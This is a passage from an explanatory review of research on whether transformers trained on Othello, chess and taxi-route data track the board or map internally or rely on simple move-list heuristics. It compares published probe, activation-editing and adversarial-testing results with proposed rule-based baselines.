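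Four opening positions are weak evidence about a whole game, because many discs change colour several times. The closest published figures are for predicting the board rather than legal moves. Garg trained classifiers to predict the contents of each square from simple summaries of the move list. Given only the square's position and the move number, the best classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for chance. Adding information about the last few moves raised this to 66%. Adding who had played on each square and how long ago raised it to 80%, still with no flips simulated. On occupied squares alone, that classifier was right only 64% of the time.

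The 80% figure doesn't convert easily into a legality score, so finding that score requires running the rules on the test games. After "C4", the no-flip board has 63 of the 64 squares correct, or 98%, yet three of the rule's five suggestions are illegal. A predictor could also have many squares wrong and still find a legal move, because it only needs a single line of discs to be correct.

The error rate from such a run could be compared with those of partly trained models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models on random Othello games, with and without prior training on text. After 20,000 games, the models' top predictions were illegal between 24% and 42% of the time. After 2 million games, the range was 8% to 17%, and on the full dataset every model was below 0.1%. If the last-flip rule's predictions were illegal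 10% of the time, it would match many of the models trained on 2 million games but still make at least 100 times as many errors as the fully trained ones. Most of the evidence against local rules would then come from the models' improvement over the last 18 million games or so.

### Changing one square inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses an internal board by editing its activations, using a probe that reads each square as black, white or empty. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activations in small steps, each of which raised the probe's probability for "black". After an edit at one layer, the next layer would often restore the old colour, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier in the game, which still encode the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

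They scored each edit by comparing the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were five legal moves, they took the model's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. In the earlier example, where D4 turns black after "C4, C3", a model that ignored the edit would still favour D3 and miss B2, F6 or both.

After the edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case on altered boards that a legal game can reach and 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Its original predictions, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. Every illegal move in the top five takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits in the reachable group produced exactly the right set of legal moves.

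The same technique shows which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if the model had learned which moves good players choose.

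A far-side rule that reads only the move list has no stored board to edit, so these results are hard to reconcile with a model that relies only on such rules. But they don't show how the model works out the colours. A network that stored a no-flip board and read legal moves off it would respond to edits just as well, though its legality score would reveal the error, because it would go wrong at the second move of every game. The intervention therefore supports the claim that the model uses a board, and the legality score supports the claim that the board is nearly always right.

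### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues needed a probe with a hidden layer to read the board well. Its error rate fell to 1.7% at the model's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, never got below 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

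Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg revised that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used the same trained model but changed the probe's labels for each square to "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe works well with these labels, and Garg's replication was right about 99% of the time. Nanda's write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, explains that the model predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc has the mover's colour is more useful than whether it is black.

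The labels matter so much because a weighted sum cannot multiply two facts together. Write *c* = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and *t* = 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when *c* and *t* match, so its relative colour is

*m* = *c* × *t*.

After "C4, C3", Black is to move and D4 is white, so *m* = −1 and the disc is "yours". If the model stores *m* and *t*, a probe can recover the absolute colour only by computing the product *c* = *m* × *t*, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe cannot. The activations contained the board, but the black-and-white labels made it hard for a linear probe to read.

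Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read which discs the latest move had flipped. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise reported a linear representation of the board, and editing it changed the model's moves. A linear representation is also simpler to edit, because a researcher can add the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step.

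The relabelling helps explain how the model could get from a board to a legal move. If "C3 is yours" and "C4 is mine" each correspond to a direction in the activations, a single neuron can add them and respond when both are true, which is the pattern that makes C2 legal in the running example. The relabelling doesn't explain how the model gets from the move list to those directions.

### Rules found inside the network

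The model's architecture makes it nearly impossible to replay the game move by move, as the simulator does. A transformer processes all the moves in parallel, layer by layer, and each layer can use only the results of lower layers. It cannot compute the board after move 20 and then use that board in the same layer to compute the board after move 21. Replaying a 60-move game would therefore take far more than the model's eight layers.

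*othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post, applies this argument to a smaller model for six-by-six Othello. Replaying a game would take 31 layers, but the model had eight and seemed to finish computing the board in about five. After the first attention layer, a probe could read almost perfectly which squares were empty, which only requires checking which moves have already appeared. A probe for the colours took until the sixth layer to reach 99.1% accuracy. The model therefore seems to find the empty squares first, for every position at once, and then refine the colours.

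In 2024, student researchers proposed that Othello-GPT, which was trained on the eight-by-eight game, had learned a bag of heuristics. They split the model's task into two steps, working out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board, and looked for rules in each.

Their main example for the first step is a rule about the left end of row 4. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the model shifts its encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for discs belonging to the player who just moved. This is often right, because a disc placed on A4 often captures along the row. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs they hold. If A4 was legal because of a diagonal capture, for example, B4 may still belong to the other player, and the rule will shift its encoding towards the wrong colour. In such cases the students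 saw the model take longer to settle on the colours, with later layers correcting the mistake.

They saw the same back-and-forth when they applied a probe at successive layers. The probability that a square was "yours" often rose and fell several times before it settled, which they took as a sign that the model was combining many rules, each right most of the time. They also found a mechanism for telling empty squares from occupied ones. The model used it in all 50 games they examined, though they did not check whether it was the only such mechanism.

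In the second step, they looked for neurons that detect a pattern of discs that makes a move legal. They counted 1,036 such patterns, each an unbroken line of one or more "yours" discs with a "mine" disc at the far end. They scored each neuron's detection with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the patterns that it detects, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

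Neurons of this kind in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the students included all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9. These figures may be too low, because the students may have counted patterns that can't occur. A corner square has three directions with seven squares in each, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 patterns, and the same count over all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036. But 76 of those patterns belong to the four central squares, which nobody ever plays. If the students divided by 1,036, neurons that covered every possible pattern would score only 92.7%.

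To test whether the neurons affect the model's predictions, the students switched them off in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and raised that of the other moves by 0.03%. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the matching move by 15%. The students suggested that the last layer lowers the probability of legal moves that earlier layers have raised too far, because a model trained on random games should give every legal move the same probability. The small effects in the middle layers are to be expected if many neurons contribute to each prediction, but they also mean that no single neuron explains much of any prediction.

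Some other neurons, which the students called clock neurons, respond mainly to the move number. The students suspected they help predict when a square is likely to be playable. Corners, for example, cannot be reached in the first few moves but are common later. In the middle layers, the model also tended to give higher scores to squares next to a disc than to other illegal squares, even when a move there would outflank nothing. This resembles the neighbour rule, which may be one of the model's early approximations.

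The A4 rule and the clock neurons are heuristics in the sense used here. The pattern neurons are different, because a complete list of patterns, applied to a correct board, is the legality rule written out case by case. An ordinary program that checks every square in every direction would look much the same if it ran all its checks in parallel. The pattern neurons therefore show that the model has no single reusable procedure for legality, but they do not show that its check is approximate.

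A bachelor's thesis, written up after the students' report, found mild evidence against the bag of heuristics. It tested a family of flipping rules by comparing neurons' activations when a rule was true and when it was false. Each rule is true when a certain number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "yours" disc. These rules share a short description that applies across different squares, directions and distances. If they account for most of the flips, the model's method is more systematic than a collection of unrelated rules. Whether either method counts as a "world model" depends partly on how the term is defined.

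The students planned to test their account by rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they had found. Nobody appears to have published a complete version. The closest attempt is *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the trees give readable rules for individual neurons, and the neurons that implement outflanking are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. But the trees take the true board as their input, so a rebuilt model would still need rules that produce the board from the moves.

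A rebuilt model would use rules found inside the network, so a high score would show that the researchers had described the network well. But a heuristic baseline is written without looking inside the network, so its score shows how well local rules can perform the task, whether or not the network uses them.

### What the later Othello studies compared their models with

Yuan and Søgaard looked for evidence of an internal board without using probes. They took two models' final activations for the same positions and searched for a rotation-like mapping from one set to the other. Their algorithm aligned the models with up to 99% accuracy, even when given no matched pairs. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

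The study's alignment comparison needs a heuristic control but doesn't have one. Two networks that had both learned the no-flip rule would also have similar activations, since they would store the same wrong board. A researcher could check for this by measuring how well each network aligns with a table of simple facts, such as who played on each square and when. If the networks aligned much better with each other than with the table, their shared structure would have to include more than those facts.

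Yuan and Søgaard also asked their models to produce two moves in a row. On the full random dataset, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal, the two-move error rate would have stayed below 0.2%. They see the gap as showing a limit of next-move tests. Running the last-flip rule on the same two-move task would be useful, because a model that tracks the board should find the second move little harder than the first.

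*MetaOthello* trains models on variants of the game, alone and in pairs. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In another, DelFlank, a player can move next to any disc of their own, and captured discs disappear. A third, Iago, keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. To compare games with different numbers of legal moves, the study defines the score

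α = 1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*) / *D*(*P*, *U*),

where *P* is the correct distribution over next moves, *Q* the model's, *U* a uniform guess over all 65 moves (including a pass), and *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A perfect model scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The model trained only on standard Othello averaged 0.995.

The uniform guess is a weak baseline, and *MetaOthello* reports no score for a rule-based player. At the first move, *P* is spread over four legal moves, so *D*(*P*, *U*) = ln(65/4) = 2.79. The neighbour rule spreads its probability over 12 squares, so *D*(*P*, *Q*) = ln(12/4) = 1.10. Its α is therefore 0.61, which seems high for a rule that ignores colour and gives two thirds of its probability to illegal moves. At the second move, the no-flip rule gives zero probability to the legal move C3, so its α is minus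 infinity, the same problem that arises with log loss.

*MetaOthello* does include a simple control for a different claim. A model trained on two games has to infer from the moves which one is being played. A probe could predict the game from the model's activations, but the move list alone might be enough to identify it. The study therefore trained a second probe only on which move came at which point in the game. On a mixture of standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe on activations did no better than this baseline in layers 1 to 4. In layers 5 to 8 it was reliably better, with about 90% accuracy. Without the baseline, the early-layer results might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already identified the game in those layers.

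The mixture also provides indirect evidence against the no-flip rule. Standard Othello and NoMidFlip differ only in which discs change colour, so a rule that ignores flips gives the same moves in both. The mixed model gave 0.01% of its probability to moves that were legal only in the wrong game. When the researchers disabled the part of the network that distinguishes the two games, that share rose to 1.15%, while the total probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. The model's predictions therefore depend on details of flipping that barely affect an average legality score.

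## Chess: how much can be read straight from the move list

Othello discs change colour when later moves flip them, but a chess piece stays the same until it is captured or, if it is a pawn, promoted. A list of start and end squares therefore records the path of every piece, and a short search along that path shows what is on a given square without replaying the game. This makes a high legality score harder to interpret in chess than in Othello.

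### Following a piece back through the list

To find out what is on a square, look for the latest move that mentions it:

- If that move starts from the square, the square is empty.
- If no move mentions the square, it holds whatever it held at the start of the game.
- If that move ends on the square, the piece came from the move's start square. Repeat the search from there, using only earlier moves, until you reach a square that no earlier move mentions. The piece is the one that began the game on that square.

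Toshniwal and colleagues illustrate their tests with the opening "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6". Six moves have gone by, so it is White's turn. (Chess has no passes, so counting moves is enough.) The rule gives these results:

| Square | Latest mention | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| F3 | End of g1f3; no earlier move mentions G1 | White knight |
| C6 | End of b8c6; no earlier move mentions B8 | Black knight |
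| D2 | Start of d2d4 | Empty |
| F1 | None | White bishop |
| E3 | None | Empty |

If White now plays f3e5, the knight captures the pawn on E5, and the search from E5 takes two steps, to F3 and then to G1. The pawn moved to E5 earlier, so the search skips that move. Ordinary captures therefore need no special handling in a backward search. A forward rule, which would follow the black pawn from E7 to E5, would also have to check whether a later move ended on E5.

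Castling needs a patch because it moves two pieces and the notation records only the king's move. Suppose the opening continues "f1b5 a7a6 e1g1" instead. The rook has moved from H1 to F1, but H1 never appears in the list, and F1 last appears as the square the bishop left. The rule therefore wrongly places a rook on H1 and leaves F1 empty. The patch is to add "h1f1" to the list whenever a king goes from E1 to G1, and to add the corresponding rook move for the other kinds of castling.

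Promotion is simpler. The move "a7a8q" turns a pawn into a queen, so a search that reaches the final letter has to stop there and report a queen. The last patch is for en passant, in which a pawn captures an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. After "e2e4 a7a6 e4e5 d7d5 e5d6", the black pawn on D5 is gone, but no move after "d7d5" includes D5, so the unpatched rule still reports a pawn there.

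Knowing which piece is on a square narrows down its moves. A bishop on F1 could reach seven squares on an empty board. In the example position, five of them are legal, and White's own pawn on G2 blocks the other two. A rule that traced only the bishop and picked one of the seven at random would give a legal move 71% of the time. Tracing the other squares on the bishop's path avoids the two blocked squares. The rule must also check that the move doesn't leave White's king under attack, which means tracing the king and every piece that might attack it.

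### A heuristic, or the state itself?

With its patches, the piece-following rule is exact. A program that runs it on all 64 squares, and also checks the last move and whether the kings and rooks have moved, has the facts that determine the legal moves. It is then a full simulator that reads the move list backwards. A predictor that traces only the piece it moves tracks one fact of the state exactly, and relies on the heuristic assumption that the path is clear and the king is safe.

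In Othello, the colour of one disc can depend on the colours of several others, which depend on others in turn. In chess, apart from the patches, the search follows a single chain, with one step for each move the piece has made. A model could therefore predict legal moves by looking up the few squares that matter each time, without representing the whole board. Its legality score alone would not distinguish it from a model that keeps all 64 squares up to date.

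A rule that is clearly a heuristic could predict a piece's type from the shape of its last move. The move g1f3 is L-shaped, so the piece is a knight, whichever piece began the game on g1. The move d2d4 could be made by a pawn, a rook or a queen, so the rule's prediction would be a guess. Nobody appears to have published a score for either this shape rule or piece-following on a chess model's test set.

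*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) gives some evidence about how a network reads the move list. It studied the attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to read, in one of Toshniwal and colleagues' models. Averaged over the first ten moves of 1,000 games, 37 of the 144 heads showed one of four regular patterns. The most common, in 20 heads, was to read back over all the earlier moves of one player. This is compatible with piece-following but doesn't test it, because a head that looked for the most recent move to a particular square would look in a different place in each game, and averaging would hide the pattern. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei) proposes an algorithm by which a similar model computes the board.

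### Asking a model where the pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess as a testbed because its notation lets researchers test how well a model tracks the board without training a probe. They prompt the model with a game followed by the start square of the next move, and the model predicts the end square as its next token. In their example position, "f1" has five correct end squares. To test start squares as well, they inserted piece letters into a random 15% to 25% of the training moves. After "N", both f3 and b1 are correct start squares.

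The test used 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game and reached by a sequence that did not occur in training. With 200,000 training games, the model trained with piece letters always found a legal start square for the type of piece that moved next, and did so 99.6% of the time for other types. The model mentioned earlier, trained on the same games without piece letters, chose a legal end square 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece the player actually moved, and 91.9% of the time when it named a different piece.

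The illegal end squares can be sorted by which part of the piece-following rule would have prevented them. These are the counts per 1,000 prompts for models trained without piece letters, using the pieces that players actually moved:

| Training games | Wrong type of piece | Another piece in the way | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

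Errors about the moving piece almost disappear with more data, while errors involving several pieces decline much more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may imitate the clear paths and safe kings in its training games instead of computing whether a path is clear or a king is safe.

A breakdown of the last column supports this. When the king was already in check and the prompt named another piece, the model trained on 200,000 games left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases. For pieces the player had not chosen to move, the figure was 16 of 33. The model never made this error in the 835 cases where the king was neither in check nor the piece moving. Those cases were 84% of the sample, so a rule that ignored king safety could also get a good average score while failing in many of the remaining cases.

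The study's "random legal" baseline picks at random from the legal end squares and matches the human player's choice 19.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on 200,000 games. This baseline is the reverse of a heuristic baseline, because it uses the exact board state but no information about which moves are good. Beating it is not evidence that a model tracks the board, since the model trained on 15,000 games matches the human move 26.7% of the time even though 26% of its end squares are illegal.

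Limiting how far back the model can look tests more directly whether it uses the move list the way a piece-following rule does. Since every test position is at least 51 moves into a game, a window of about 25 moves never reaches the start. A piece-following rule with the same window would lose track of any piece that moved early and then stayed put, such as a castled king. With 15,000 training games, the window lowered the share of legal end squares from 74.0% to 69.5%, a smaller drop than with 50,000 games. The published figure for 200,000 games is 95.8%, but all five scores in that row are identical to those for the Performer, another type of network. The Performer's error counts match those scores, so the windowed row may be a copying mistake.

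Toshniwal and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that keeps a fixed-size memory and can't look back at the move list. When trained on 50,000 games, the LSTM predicted a legal end square 73.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the transformer. This fits the idea that the transformer benefits from looking back at earlier moves, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

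### Opponents that look for an illegal reply

All these scores are averages over positions from ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity instead had an adversary play White against each model, starting from ten-move openings taken from the training games. For each legal move, the adversary computes the probability the model would give its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. A variant sums the probabilities of all the illegal replies it considers. The table gives the variant's results against the models trained only to predict the next token.

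| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Games in which the adversary succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess program Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human, from the website Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% |

The model trained on 10 million random games has almost the same average score as the one trained on 16 million human games, but the adversary beat it about twice as often. The human-game model's advantage depends partly on familiar positions. When 60 random legal moves replaced the normal opening, the original adversary's success rate against the human-game model rose from about 38% to 86%.

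"Success" here includes both illegal moves and games in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the original adversary's 97% consists of 44.5% illegal moves and 50.2% false endings, with a small remainder. The 17% and 67% for that model's less adversarial opponents also include false endings. The breakdown is only a rough guide, because the two parts add up to 26% for the random opponent, not 67%.

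Even the lower figure is far above what the average score suggests. After the opening, the model has about 43 turns left in a game of average length. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.14% per move would produce an illegal move in about 6% of games. The measured figure was 6.0% when the model also chose its opponent's moves. The adversary raised it to 44.5% by steering towards positions that ordinary games seldom reach.

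Some failures may have more to do with game length than with chess. Balogh and Jelasity also trained models on the full set of legal moves at each step. The one trained this way on human games made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, but the variant still succeeded against it in 95.1% of games. Many models trained this way broke down suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest training games. Piece-following works at any length, so a model that carried it out exactly would not fail there. But these models learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest game, which could disrupt a model that otherwise tracks the board well.

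### Editing the board in a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation gives the type of piece and its end square but usually leaves out the start square. A rule can read directly from "Nf3" that F3 holds a knight, but it can mark G1 as empty only after checking which knight could have reached F3. A baseline written for this notation can't simply be reused for one that includes the start square, or vice versa.

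The larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying stored games. Probes read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get the whole board right about 77% of the time.

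Karvonen then tested whether the model uses this board. In each of 5,000 positions, he picked a piece that the model was about to move, removed it from the model's activations by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece, and sampled five moves, leaving the move list unchanged. Of the edited model's moves, 92.0% were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model, which often still moved that piece.

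As in Othello, a rule that reads only the move list would not react to such an edit. The published figures show that the edit did more than discourage the model from moving the removed piece, which alone would still have left it with mostly legal moves, since most other moves are legal with or without that piece. Of the edited model's moves, 14.6% were illegal on the original board but only 8.0% on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone. A queen's move to the emptied square would be one example. The unedited model's moves were illegal on the original board just 0.1% of the time.

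The same study shows that a model can perform worse on unfamiliar games for reasons other than a lack of ability. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a direction for "high skill" to the model's activations raised the rate to 43.2%. The model had apparently treated the random moves as a sign of poor players and imitated their level of play.

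### Boards unlike any in training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a model the board itself instead of the move list, so their test concerns the rules of movement and not state tracking. They removed every training position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, and every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. On test boards of these two kinds, the model's moves were legal 97.2% and 97.6% of the time, which rules out recall of stored positions.

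The model chose a legal move in 96.45% of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The pawns are in their usual places, so a rule that always answers "e2e4" would score 100%. On boards containing only kings, white rooks and up to 15 white knights, the model scored 90.2%. Moving any knight to a square free of White's own pieces would always be legal on these boards.

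The full games are better evidence. In Chess960, 99.36% of the model's moves were legal, which rules out heuristics tied to home squares, such as treating whatever starts on C1 as a bishop. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% were legal.

On puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, the model made only four illegal moves in 1,000. All four moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield its king. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 puzzles, so the model usually handled pins correctly. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that a probe can detect pins in the activations of a similar model much better than a baseline that reads only the raw board. A rule that moves each piece correctly but ignores pins would be a useful comparison for both results.

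## Navigation: street maps, grids and rules for choosing a turn

The rules of Othello and chess fit on a few pages, and the hard part of predicting a legal move is keeping track of the position. In street navigation, following a list of turns on a map is easy, but the map is a long list of facts that a sequence model has to learn entirely from example routes. A navigation heuristic is therefore a rule that picks turns without using most of the map.

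### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built the best-known navigation test from records of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way street segments. A two-way street counts as two segments. Each segment is labeled with one of eight compass directions, and no two exits from an intersection share a label. A training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the directions taken and an end token, for example "origin 12, destination 871, N, N, NE, end". A full simulator starts at the origin and looks up each direction in a table of the 9,846 segments.

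The researchers trained a separate model on each of three kinds of route. The first training set has 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, found after lengthening the streets by random amounts to imitate traffic. The third has 91 million random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random exits for up to 100 steps.

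In the table, compression measures whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike, and distinction measures whether it treats different states differently. In the detour rows, each step has the stated probability that a random legal turn replaces the model's choice.

| Measure | Untrained network | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
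| Probe finds the current intersection | 10% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | – | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | – | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | – | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | – | 0% | 0% | 97% |
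| Valid routes, 75% detours | – | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The rounded legality scores don't distinguish the three trained models, none of which is perfect, but their performance on detours does. Both models trained on shortest paths fail on almost every route once one turn in ten is a detour, while the random-walk model still completes most routes when three turns in four are detours.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new model on the same shortest paths and got almost the same results, including a compression score of 0.108. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99.3% to 69.2%. Routes in that training set average about 38 turns, so roughly 32% of routes would include a detour. That is close to the 30-point drop, so a single detour seems to ruin nearly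 every route in which it occurs. This is probably because, apart from ties, all the shortest paths to a destination leave a given intersection by the same exit, so the training data contain no examples of reaching that destination after taking a different one.

Changing the training objective helped only a little, and much less than switching to random walks. Zhong and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens ahead, with extra terms to keep their internal states consistent. The best of these had a compression score of 0.143 and produced valid routes 73% of the time with 1% detours.

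Longer training may help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained a narrower network on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% detours, and a version that also learned to predict its own next internal state did so 95% of the time. The paper reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for these models. *World Modeling in Transformers* rescored both with the original code and got 0.523 and 0.556, so some of the apparent gain in compression may come from differences in scoring.

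### What a blind guess would score

The untrained network's 3% is a very low estimate of chance performance. An intersection has 9,846/4,580, or about 2.15, exits on average, so a direction picked at random from the eight is legal about 27% of the time. Always answering with the most widely available direction does at least as well, because 27% is the average over all eight. These scores would differ somewhat on the test routes, which visit some intersections more often than others. The untrained network probably does worse because its vocabulary also includes a token for every intersection, and none of those is ever a legal turn.

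If the untrained network represents chance, the blind guess achieves (27 − 3)/(100 − 3), or about 25%, of the trained models' improvement over chance without using any information about the route.

Whole routes are a much harder test for a crude rule than single turns. A rule that chose a legal turn 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 38-turn route without an illegal turn only 14% of the time. To produce valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, as the trained models do, they must choose a legal turn roughly 99.9% of the time.

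### Stronger rules for choosing a turn

A heuristic baseline for the taxi data could include these rules:

- Repeat the last direction. This works until the street ends or bends enough to change its compass label.
- Undo the last move. This works on two-way streets and fails on one-way streets.
- Head for the goal. The rule knows where the origin and destination are but not which streets exist. It adds up the moves so far to estimate the taxi's position, then picks the compass direction closest to the destination.
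- Take the most common exit. The rule finds training routes to the same destination that contain the same last few turns, and copies what most of them did next.

The last rule could work surprisingly well on shortest paths. Each combination of intersection and destination appears in that training set about five times on average, though much more often in busy areas, and the routes nearly always continue the same way from there. A rule that matches enough of these situations using the last few turns could copy the right exit without computing the taxi's location.

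The first turn is a special case because the origin token names the taxi's current location. A table of the first turns that followed each origin in training would almost always give a legal turn. The origin becomes less informative as the ride continues, so researchers should report each rule's score by the number of turns taken.

Nobody appears to have published legality scores for any of these rules on the taxi data. The nearest figure comes from *World Modeling in Transformers*, which measures how often a guess matches the complete set of legal exits at an intersection. Always guessing the most common set is right for 9.6% of intersections.

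Two studies of other navigation tasks did compare models with simple rules. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) trained a model to find paths through synthetic graphs and compared its paths with those of a rule that always steps to the node that seems closest to the goal. More than 75% of the paths were identical, so the rule describes the model well. But it is not an independent baseline, because it calculates distances from the model's own embeddings, the vectors the model learned for each node, and so uses the model's knowledge of the graph.

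*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) trained a transformer and an LSTM on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 positions. Each room has only four different observations, so many positions look alike. Both models learned to predict the next observation almost perfectly, but the routes planned with them improved on a simple fallback path only about 30% of the time.

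### Undoing the last move on a grid

On a grid where every street is two-way, undoing the last move is always legal. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained a model on random walks through four-by-four grids of this kind. A walk alternates between place names and directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names are random and change for every walk, so the model can't memorise a map as the taxi models can and has to work out the layout from the walk so far.

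The model's next-step accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of a walk, fell to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% beyond 30. Its preference for undoing its last move over other legal moves was highest on the shortest walks, lower at 11 steps and close to zero on long ones. The researchers concluded that the model begins with a simple local rule and switches to a map once it has enough information.

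Simple rules do very well on this test. The 16 places have an average of three exits each, so a random choice among the four directions is legal 75% of the time, or slightly more because random walks visit the central places more often. If the accuracy score counts only whether the direction is legal, the model at 11 steps did worse than random choice. The undo rule scores 100% at every length, even if it must also name the next place, because that name is already in the walk. The model's recovery to 96% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has a map.

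The early preference for going back is weak evidence too, because an ideal predictor would have it as well. In a random walk, every legal exit is equally likely. The exit that leads back is certainly legal, while any other may turn out to be blocked by the edge of the grid. The best prediction therefore gives the way back at least as much probability as any other direction, with the advantage disappearing once the layout is clear. In the model, this advantage was small. At its highest it was 0.114 logits, which makes going back only about 12% more probable than a typical legal alternative. (An appendix describes the early rule as "don't go backwards", but by the study's own definition a positive value means that the model favours going back.)

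The dip to 71% is harder to explain, because neither the undo rule nor an ideal predictor would produce one. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model stops using the rule before its map is good enough to replace it.

Better evidence came from editing the model's activations. In the loop test, the model is given a walk such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST" and must predict the next place. The answer is "aa", since the four moves form a square. A rule that always predicts the second-to-last place would give "cc". That rule works only on the shortest loops, such as "aa NORTH bb SOUTH".

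The researchers erased the model's activations at every direction word except the last, leaving the place names intact, and repeated this at the input to each of the 12 layers. On the shortest loops, accuracy was 65% after erasing at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 consistently read the place before last, which the undo rule requires. On loops of four to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero after erasing at early layers and jumped to 100% at layer 8 or later. By then, the model had already combined the information from the direction words elsewhere and no longer depended on them.

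A probe also read each place's coordinates most accurately from the activations at layer 8. Together, these results support a quick mechanism for going back and a slower one that works out positions. They don't show the model switching between the two during a walk, because the ablations compared layers and loop lengths, not early and late steps. The researchers also didn't edit the coordinates to test whether the model uses them.

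By contrast, when the researchers erased the direction words in models trained to find shortest paths on these grids, accuracy recovered gradually across the layers. One of these models was trained only on walks that visited all 16 places exactly once. It found the shortest path every time after such a walk, but never after walks of other lengths. As with the taxi data, training on random walks seems to encourage a more general method than training on shortest paths.

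### A map and a compass inside the taxi model

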